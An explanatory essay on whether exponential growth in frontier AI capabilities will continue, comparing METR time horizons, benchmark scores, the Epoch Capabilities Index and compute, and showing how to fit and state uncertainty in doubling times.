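# Extrapolating the Exponential Growth of AI Capabilities, and Whether to Bet on Its Continuation

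## What is growing, and what the bet on continuation says

For several years, measures of what the best artificial intelligence (AI) models of the day can do have risen by roughly the same factor in each equal span of time. These frontier models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and now write software, solve mathematical problems and operate other programs. Forecasters disagree about whether this growth will continue at the same pace for another one to three years or is about to stall.

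The measure most quoted in this debate is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the time horizon for software and related work. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a review of the evidence by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that GPT-2 (2019) could do tasks that take people a few seconds, GPT-4 (2023) could do tasks that take a few minutes, and the frontier models of September 2026 had passed 16 hours, all at 50% success. The time horizon doubled about every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since.

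METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks to the old suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

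The bet is that AI capabilities will keep growing exponentially. The inputs developers use to improve models have grown exponentially too, including computing power, money, electricity, data and research work. According to 80,000 Hours, the computation used for training has grown more than fourfold a year. If capabilities are rising only because developers keep increasing these inputs, they will stop rising when developers stop increasing them.

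### Exponentials, S-curves and plateaus

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal span of time. Its doubling time $d$ is the time in which it doubles, so that a quantity starting at $x_0$ reaches

$$x(t) = x_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

after a time $t$. On a logarithmic scale, where the steps from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100 take up equal space, such growth is a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. Growth that speeds up bends the line upward.

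Small differences in doubling time compound quickly:

| Further time | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | × 8 | × 3.3 |
| 2 years | × 64 | × 11 |
| 3 years | × 512 | × 35 |

80,000 Hours puts the 80% time horizon at about three hours in September 2026. Three more years at the slower rate would bring it to about 106 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The faster rate would bring it to about 1,500 hours, most of a working year. The rate also affects when a given level is reached. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, which would take 40 months at the faster rate and 70 at the slower. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi warns that slight changes in how fast things accelerate can move the forecast date dramatically.

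The rival shape is the S-curve, or sigmoid, which starts like an exponential, slows and levels off at a ceiling. Its standard form is the logistic curve,

$$x(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

where $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ the initial growth rate and $t_0$ the date of the inflection point. The inflection point is where growth per unit of time stops rising and starts to fall; on a logistic curve it comes at half the ceiling. The proportional growth rate along the curve is $k(1 - x/L)$. A quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling therefore still grows at nine tenths of its original rate, and anyone looking at noisy data would struggle to see the difference.

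A plateau occurs when the growth rate falls to near zero and stays there. People also use the word for milder slowdowns, such as a doubling time that lengthens from four months to twelve. Growth would still be exponential in that case, and a quantity that doubles every year is eight times larger after three years.

### The bet, and three claims that go beyond it

The bet on continuation is that the measured growth rate will hold for one to three more years. On a logarithmic chart, this means drawing a straight line through the recent points and extending it by only that much.

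The wording doesn't specify which stretch of history supplies the rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows why this matters. In January 2026 the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. The trend since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster and raised her median guess to 24 hours. A few weeks later a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. That single measurement was very noisy (its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours), so it is weak evidence for any particular doubling time. But it does show how quickly forecasts based on different stretches of the same history can diverge.

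Someone can bet on continuation without expecting growth to last forever. 80,000 Hours expects the drivers of progress to last until at least 2028. It also expects shortages of chips, power and researchers to slow progress around 2030, unless AI helps to overcome them.

The bet also doesn't require growth to speed up. The main evidence for acceleration is a study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released by METR on 5 November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the estimate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead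 and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, a range that covers both slight and sharp acceleration. Acceleration would push the measure above the extended line, so a bet that it will reach *at least* that line would win, but a bet that it will stay within a narrow band around the line would lose.

Some also claim that the trend leads to general or superhuman intelligence. 80,000 Hours quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in January 2026 that if the exponential continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. That follows only if what is growing exponentially covers essentially everything, and many people who accept the trend reject that premise. In the strongest sceptical case that 80,000 Hours can construct, AI will probably become superhuman at clearly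 defined tasks, but it will stay poor at ill-defined, long-running work because nobody can check the results quickly enough to train on them. Someone who believes this could still bet that the trend on METR's tasks will continue. So could Naam, whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models handle far shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply.

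### Why people expect a plateau

Opposition to the bet usually starts as an intuition, and it takes two forms which people tend to run together.

One argument against the bet is that every exponential ends, which is true, but showing that this one will end soon takes separate evidence. According to 80,000 Hours' figures, spending on training has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and a large training run in 2028 might cost $10 billion. At that rate of growth, a single run would cost roughly $100 trillion about ten years later, as much as the whole world produces in a year. The growth in spending must therefore stop within a decade or so, but the bet covers only one to three years and could still be won.

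Predictions of when AI progress will level off have been wrong before. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) uses the term "exponential blindness" for repeatedly underestimating AI progress. Its example is a preprint in which University of Pennsylvania researchers interpreted METR's data as an S-curve about to flatten. On the day the preprint came out, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. These two releases are evidence against an imminent plateau, but they can't rule out an S-curve with a higher ceiling, so the Foundation goes too far in treating them as a refutation.

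The other form of the argument names a particular limit and claims that it is close. For example, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, places the limit at about our own level of knowledge, give or take an order of magnitude. The first reason it gives is that Moore's law, the long-running rise in the power of computer chips, is slowing. This kind of argument is better than the general one because it can be checked, but this example is only partly right. 80,000 Hours attributes the fourfold yearly growth in training computation to higher spending (a factor of 2.5), faster chips (1.3) and chips better suited to AI (1.3). A slowdown in chips would reduce that growth, but most of it has come from spending, which is probably the first place to look for a nearby limit.

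### Carlini's two futures

Nicholas Carlini, who works on machine learning security, wrote *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) in March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic. He said he would not be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if after five years they were merely better and cheaper in the ordinary way. He expected something in between and asked readers to keep wide margins of error.

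Carlini's model for the optimistic future is Moore's law, in which a technology helps to improve itself. Engineers needed computers with 5-nanometre chips to design 3-nanometre ones, just as a machinist needs a fairly precise machine to build a more precise one. Language models might also help to improve themselves. Carlini pointed to DeepSeek's r1, whose developers had an earlier model attempt hard problems and then trained it towards the correct attempts.

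Carlini used NASA as his example of a plateau. NASA received 0.1% of the federal budget in 1958, and its share grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. An intelligent person in the mid-1960s could have extrapolated that growth to bases on the Moon and people on Mars. Within five more years the share had halved, and it never recovered. Carlini attributes this to the programme having achieved its feats by brute force without paying for itself. He thought language models also owed much to brute force, since the most expensive training run cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later. The Moon landings took place between 1969 and 1972, when NASA's funding was already falling, which ought to worry anyone who watches only outputs.

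Around 2021, Carlini was fairly sure, wrongly, that a program trained to predict the next word would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Physical law explains why no tower or balloon will reach the Moon, but he knew of no comparable law for language models, only limits that critics had proposed and models had then exceeded. He advised sceptics to write down in advance which limit they thought models would never exceed. The last candidate on his own list was the inability to generate new knowledge, "maybe the last barrier", though he found this hard to define because most new ideas are old ones applied somewhere else. He still believed that something fundamental would get in the way of exponential growth, but said he had no idea what.

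He also said what he would expect to see under each future. If models were going to improve themselves, he expected someone to show within a year or two how to train the next generation on the outputs of the current one. If a plateau was coming, he expected more releases like GPT-4.5, an expensive OpenAI model that he judged only slightly better than GPT-4, and he expected investors to balk at funding rounds in the hundreds of billions of dollars unless the benefits were obvious. Some twenty months later, the signs favour continuation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct solutions, now takes up most training computation, according to 80,000 Hours, and frontier AI brings in around $100 billion a year. The NASA story remains possible, since it depends on how long people will keep paying. Carlini's later view leans a little further towards change. In *Are large language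 models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) writes that these models "may be transformative over the next few years", and discloses that he works at Anthropic and would gain financially from their success.

### Three ways to pass the frontier of human knowledge

Carlini's last barrier is close to the milestone that many forecasters care about most. The frontier of human knowledge separates what at least one person knows or can do from what no one yet knows or can do. "AI passes the frontier" can mean at least three things, which differ greatly in difficulty.

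It can mean that a model solves one problem that no human had solved, which has already happened. The research group Epoch AI keeps a collection of 50 unsolved math research problems whose solutions a computer program can check. 80,000 Hours reports that by September 2026 Epoch listed six of them as solved by AI.

It can mean that models do this routinely. This may be starting to happen in mathematics. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that its best internal model had solved over 100 open problems, and 80,000 Hours puts the number in the hundreds by October. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no laboratory and a proof can be checked. 80,000 Hours expects other fields to follow over the next year or two, beginning with those that share these features, such as theoretical physics and computer science. That is an extrapolation, and the organisation says it has no clear benchmark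 for it.

The most demanding definition, used by Lifland and colleagues, is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Current models are some way from that. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

METR's time horizon rates tasks by how long they take skilled people, so it can't include problems that nobody has ever solved. Predicting when AI will solve such problems therefore requires a further argument beyond the trend line.

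That argument comes late in a forecaster's work. The forecaster first has to choose a measure, fit a trend, put a margin of error on the doubling time, and check whether an S-curve fits the same points equally well. If it does, the forecaster can ask how long trends of unknown cause usually last, then look for causes that would slow the growth (limits on compute, money, power, data and method) or speed it up (AI's own contribution to research). The forecaster then has to check the resulting trend against evidence from real work before using it to predict a date for passing the frontier. A bet is worth placing only after these steps, on terms that someone else can score.

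## Choosing a measure to extrapolate

A forecaster has to choose a quantity to extrapolate, and that choice determines much of the forecast. For example, the size of the advance made by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, depends on the measure used. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models into unfamiliar interactive environments. On Artificial Analysis's own combined index (2026), Astra was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and only six points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model came last in OpenAI's own tables on Humanity's Last Exam, another hard test.

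### Percentage scores run out of room

No model can score above 100%, so a chart of percentage scores must eventually flatten, however fast the models improve. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 came close to that limit in fourteen months. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) puts the best score at the July 2025 launch at about 5%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Astra then reached 97.6%.

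| Model | Score | Odds of solving a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, July 2025 | about 5% | 1 to 19 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1 to 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 to 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | about 41 to 1 |

The last step in the table added 60 percentage points, but the next can add at most 2.4, so a plot of the scores will show a plateau that comes entirely from the test. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the best models score too high for the benchmark to separate them. One could extrapolate the odds of a correct answer instead, since odds have no ceiling, but near the top they depend on very few misses. On a set of some 40 problems, 97.6% means about one miss, and a second would have roughly halved Astra's odds.

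Astra also faced a different set of problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected version of the benchmark, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 after dealing with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A faulty problem can keep scores below 100% indefinitely, so the correction may account for some of the final jump. Leaked answers are a less likely explanation of the earlier gains. OpenAI funded the benchmark and can see 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the problems Epoch AI had held back (55%) than on the rest (25%).

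A score of this kind is hard to forecast even while it still has room to rise. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's play-money prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* thought 60–70% was the most likely result for the end of the year and gave a score of 90% or more about a 4% chance. The corrected problems make this a slightly unfair test of the traders, but most of them expected a good year of progress and their forecasts were still far too low.

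Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster still. People can solve all of its environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, introduced it in March in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and reported a score of about 0.5% for the best frontier model. In July it put the best frontier model at 30%. In September it reported two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% with its standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness using context-management features that OpenAI had designed. Only the lower score is comparable with other models' scores. Plotting the higher one would mix progress in models with progress in the software around them.

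### How METR gets a time horizon

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says a benchmark usually lasts one to three years before it saturates. Scores on its successor aren't comparable with the old ones, which leaves "nothing to draw a long-term trend line on", as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* puts it. In response, METR graded every task by how long it takes a person, which puts very easy and very hard tests on one scale with no upper end.

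*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six were single steps that took a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others took between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task was to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

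They then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and timed their attempts. A task's length $t$ is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person succeeded in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours. For some tasks they had no usable human times, so they used researchers' estimates.

Next came the models. METR connects each one to tools, lets it attempt every task several times (about eight in the original study, six now) and marks each attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve for the probability $p$ that the model succeeds at a task of length $t$:

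$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the logistic curve again, but here it runs along task length and not along calendar time, so using it doesn't build a plateau into the forecast. The fit supplies two numbers per model. When $t = h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, which makes $h$ the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. In terms of odds, the formula comes to

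$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

and the horizon for any other success rate follows from it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives it as $h\,(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}$, which for 80% is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

Suppose the fit gives a model $h = 2$ hours and $\beta = 0.86$. Its 80% horizon is $120 \times (1/4)^{1/0.86}$, or about 24 minutes. A second model with the same slope and a four-hour horizon would do better at every length:

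| Length of task | Success with a 2-hour horizon | Success with a 4-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 64% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 64% |
| 4 hours | 36% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 36% |

Doubling the 50% horizon multiplies the odds of success on any task by $2^{0.86}$, or about 1.8. If one model has a two-hour horizon and the next has a four-hour horizon, the success rate on two-hour tasks rises from 50% to 64%, which is a real improvement but not a doubling. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the two grew at about the same rate.

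A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks may still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

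A model's time horizon depends heavily on which people it is measured against. METR's professionals start each task unfamiliar with the project, as a new hire would. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The models' horizons would have been several times shorter if measured against the maintainers. Dividing every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line down a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, but the slope would change if the factor changed as tasks got longer.

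The choice of a logistic curve matters less. In a comment on *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity says that many other curves fit the success rates and still yield an exponential trend. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and finds that a different curve ranks the models in much the same way. It concludes that horizons summarise how models do on one benchmark against one set of people, and are not fixed properties of the models.

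The 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% figures. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argues that they are about ten times too high because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR's own check of its assumptions suggested that the figures should perhaps be 20% higher, though METR called this very uncertain. Because these two analyses of the same data disagree about the direction of the error, it is safer to bet on the 50% figure.

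The scale has no upper limit, but any actual set of tasks can measure only part of it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite "now nearly saturated", and since May METR has marked values above 16 hours as unreliable. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, collecting human times for the existing long tasks took several researcher-years, and the data are still incomplete. New tasks also change what METR is measuring. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that the new tasks probably differed somewhat in difficulty from the old ones and so reflected a slightly different trend. The much longer tasks added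 in November raise a larger version of the same problem.

### How the ECI joins many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends the record by stitching benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and supposed that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

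METR's formula has the same shape, but METR bases difficulty on human working time. Ho and colleagues instead estimate the difficulties, slopes and capabilities together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. They used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but they can still be compared through models in between that share some benchmarks with each.

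When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The slope determines how fast the score climbs from there. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a shallower curve. A benchmark with a steep curve separates models of similar ability well but saturates quickly.

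Epoch AI calls an ECI score on its own "an abstract number", but one can translate it back into test results. GPT-4, with an ECI score of about 126, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on a practice version of a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. GPT-5, with an ECI score of 150, scored 87% on the competition problems and 25% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath.

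The zero and units of the scale are conventions. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, and therefore the predicted scores too. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, which placed GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, or 66% higher. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5 19% higher than GPT-4. Neither percentage is meaningful, because ratios require a scale with a true zero. Exponential growth is defined by ratios, so the question of whether the ECI itself grows exponentially has no answer.

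In Ho and colleagues' units the frontier rose along a straight line, by about 0.55 a year. They also compared their capabilities with METR's horizons and found that

$$\text{time horizon} \approx e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

fitted well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (an $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect fit). Put the straight line into this formula and each year multiplies the horizon by $e^{3.69 \times 0.55}$, about 7.6. Steady progress on one chart and explosive growth on the other are the same progress in different units. So a straight ECI line is no argument against an exponential in time horizons, and people who hold up one chart to refute the other are arguing about the vertical axis.

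Even the claim that every ECI point represents the same gain in capability depends on assumptions. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects that the amount of capability between a score of 50% and one of 88% depends on the choice of a logistic curve, and that other curves can fit the data just as well. The index also reduces each model to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points to tests that are trivial for people and hard for AI, which no single axis of difficulty can place properly.

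Lewis suspects that the make-up of the tests distorts the speed-up that both the ECI and the time horizon show in 2024. Many new benchmarks for maths, coding and reasoning appeared around then, and they separate models more sharply than the older ones. METR's suite has a similar break between its tasks of a few seconds and its longer ones. If he is right, the two measures share a distortion, so neither confirms the other's acceleration. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, but a forecaster who treats the two measures as independent evidence gives their agreement too much weight.

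### What "exponential" refers to

Hours do have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that the time horizon grows exponentially, but it doesn't follow that ability does too. Lewis notes that METR measured a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one version update would be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, which nobody believes. He finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points on METR's suite. He suggests this is because the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so steady improvement in models would show up as exponential growth in human hours.

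METR's formula contains an assumption of this kind, namely that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested it in October 2026 on METR's public data, covering 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve $f$, the same for every AI, which may bend but never falls:

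$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \alpha_j - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI number $j$. If METR's assumption held exactly, $f$ would be a straight line. It turned out to be close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of that length are about equally hard for AI however long they take people. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

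This doesn't look like just an accident of fitting. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their curves on some families of tasks and scored the predictions on the others, and their curves beat the straight line on all twelve of their measures. The gain came mainly from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so recent horizons hardly change.

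Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their fit doesn't use release dates, so the method can't have produced the trend. Oddly, their estimates of ability $\alpha_j$, suitably rescaled, match METR's published chart almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than their own corrected time horizons do. METR's line may therefore track ability better than it tracks time horizons.

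Extending the trend depends on how $f$ behaves past 30 hours, where METR's public data stop. If $f$ has another flat stretch there, a slightly better model's time horizon could jump from days to weeks. If it steepens, horizons could stall even while models keep improving at the same pace. A bet on hours is partly a bet on the shape of $f$, which nobody has measured. It's therefore safer to bet that "the 50% time horizon on this set of tasks will keep doubling at this rate" than that "AI capability will keep growing exponentially", because only the first has a definite meaning.

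### Computing power and revenue

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, avoids most of these problems. It has a true zero, every operation counts the same, and it never saturates. But it measures what developers put into a model, and the ability they get from each operation changes as methods improve. If models stopped getting better while training compute kept growing, a chart of compute would not show it. Data on compute are also becoming scarcer. In the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one explanation for a gap in the compute comparisons is how little information exists for closed models, especially recent ones. Compute is useful for studying why a trend in capabilities might end, but it is a poor measure of whether the trend has ended.

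Economic indicators, such as revenue and unemployment, are at the other end. Lewis finds fault with every other measure and thinks these are the least bad, because people care about them directly. It is obvious why a doubling of unemployment would matter, but the significance of an ECI of 300 would take a lot of explaining. Revenue is also hard to saturate, and customers have some reason not to pay for test scores alone.

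Revenue depends on much besides capability, though. Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token (roughly, per word fragment) for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a price change like that raises revenue by itself. Competition lowers revenue, as do customers who take a year to change how they work. Lewis observes that AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially while any effect on employment remains hard to detect. These lags could easily outlast a bet of one to three years.

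### Erdil's objection

All these measures start from what AI does now, which Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, thinks is the wrong place to start. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reviews earlier forecasts that assumed future AI would be a better version of the AI of their day. In 2013, the researchers Frey and Osborne judged jobs by whether a programmer could write out rules for them, just before deep learning made such rules unnecessary. A 2016 magazine table of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, all widely discussed AI abilities by 2025. Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024 when he estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. Erdil considers that estimate reasonable for "LLMs, but better", but he expects most of the gains to come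 from tasks that current models can't do at all.

Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain. It performs perhaps $10^{15}$ operations a second, or $10^{24}$ over the billion seconds it takes to reach the age of 30. Developers had already used more than that in training, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that the computation needed to find one is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what the field has already used (at most about $10^{30}$) and an upper bound of $10^{45}$ for evolution's search. If cumulative computation rises a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of those fifteen orders of magnitude, which gives about a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the reasoning, then adds that the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with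 more computation.

Erdil himself grants that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and he directs his warning at forecasts "beyond a horizon of a few years". The bet on continuation concerns such tasks and ends within three years, so his objection mostly doesn't apply to it. His alternative can't settle the bet either, because a guess spread over fifteen orders of magnitude doesn't indicate whether growth will be faster or slower next year than this year.

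But "a few years" now looks like an overestimate for tasks on which models score near zero. A forecaster in March 2026 whose only data point was a score of 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 had no trend to extrapolate, and six months later the comparable score was 63%. Erdil's objection is therefore strongest against forecasts of abilities that models don't have yet, which include much of what people mean by passing the frontier of human knowledge.

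### What to ask of a measure

Nguyen and Fithian propose a checklist for measures that, like the time horizon, express ability in some outside unit. They would check whether (1) the tasks represent the real ones, (2) a single number for ability and another for difficulty are enough, (3) the unit means the same thing from task to task and people can measure it well, (4) the unit predicts which tasks AI fails, and (5) equal steps in the unit mean equal improvements. They assume the first three and test the last two. METR's tasks do well on prediction overall but fall short on equal steps because of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

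A forecaster needs a few more things, since the measure has to survive until the forecast falls due:

1. Current models should succeed at some of the tasks and fail at others. ARC-AGI-3 failed this in March 2026 because scores were near zero, and FrontierMath Tier 4 fails it now because they are near 100%.
2. It should have room for the growth the forecast predicts. Eight times a 16-hour horizon is 128 hours, which METR's old suite, with tasks of up to 30 hours, has no way of measuring.
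3. The version should be fixed in advance, including the tasks, the harness and the success rate, with a rule for what happens if the publisher changes them.
4. Someone other than the developer should publish the results, and seem likely to go on doing so. METR warns that it skips some releases, so a missing value isn't evidence of a stall.

No current measure meets all of these criteria. For a bet of one to three years, the 50% time horizon has the clearest meaning, provided METR's longer tasks remain reliable. The ECI has more room to rise before it saturates, as long as Epoch AI keeps adding harder benchmarks, but you would learn less about what models can do from winning a bet on it.

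## Fitting the trend and stating its uncertainty

A forecaster fits the trend in time horizons by drawing the best straight line through their logarithms. If the logarithms are base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per day, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time in days.

### From horizons to a doubling time

Two models are enough for a first estimate. If the horizon rises from $h_1$ to $h_2$ in $T$ days, it has doubled $\log_2(h_2/h_1)$ times, and the doubling time is

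$$d = \frac{T}{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}$$

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). That is a 91-fold rise, or 6.5 doublings, in 986 days, an average of one doubling every 151 days. Starting instead from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) gives 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or one every 113 days.

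Measurement error, rather than faster progress, could explain the gap. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At the low end, the first calculation gives 176 days and the second gives 182, so there is no speed-up. An error in the last point changes the result much more over a short period, because it is spread over fewer doublings.

A regression uses the models in between as well. Write $x_i$ for the release date of model $i$ in days and $y_i = \log_2 h_i$ for the logarithm of its horizon. The least-squares line has the slope

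$$b = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{b}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. Six of the models in METR's January table are enough to show how it works:

| Model | Days after GPT-4 | Horizon (minutes) | $\log_2$ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 237 | 3.6 | 1.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 60 | 5.91 |
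| o3 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 |

The slope is 0.0073 doublings a day, so the doubling time is 137 days. Leaving out the November 2023 version of GPT-4 raises it to 151 days, and leaving out both GPT-4 versions lowers it to 120. METR's fit to a larger set of models since 2023 gives 130.8 days. With so few points, the choice of models can change the estimate by weeks.

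### The choice of window

The choice of starting year has an even larger effect. METR's January post gives doubling times for three windows. The last column below projects one year forward from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes at each doubling time.

| Data since | Doubling time (days) | Growth in a year | Horizon in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | × 3.6 | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 | × 6.9 | 37 hours |
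| 2024 | 88.6 | × 17 | 93 hours |

METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 2023 figure. Projected in the same way, that interval becomes about 26 to 57 hours, which excludes both the 19 hours and the 93 hours projected from the other windows. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the models' attempts at them, so they show how much the result might change with a different set of tasks, but not with a different starting year. Quoting the 2023 figure with only this interval therefore understates the uncertainty.

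The long window covers many doublings, so no single bad measurement matters much. But using it means assuming one pace throughout, and its early estimates come from older tests. METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on its January tasks, so it had to splice their old estimates onto the new ones. The spliced series fits a straight line slightly less well than the original did.

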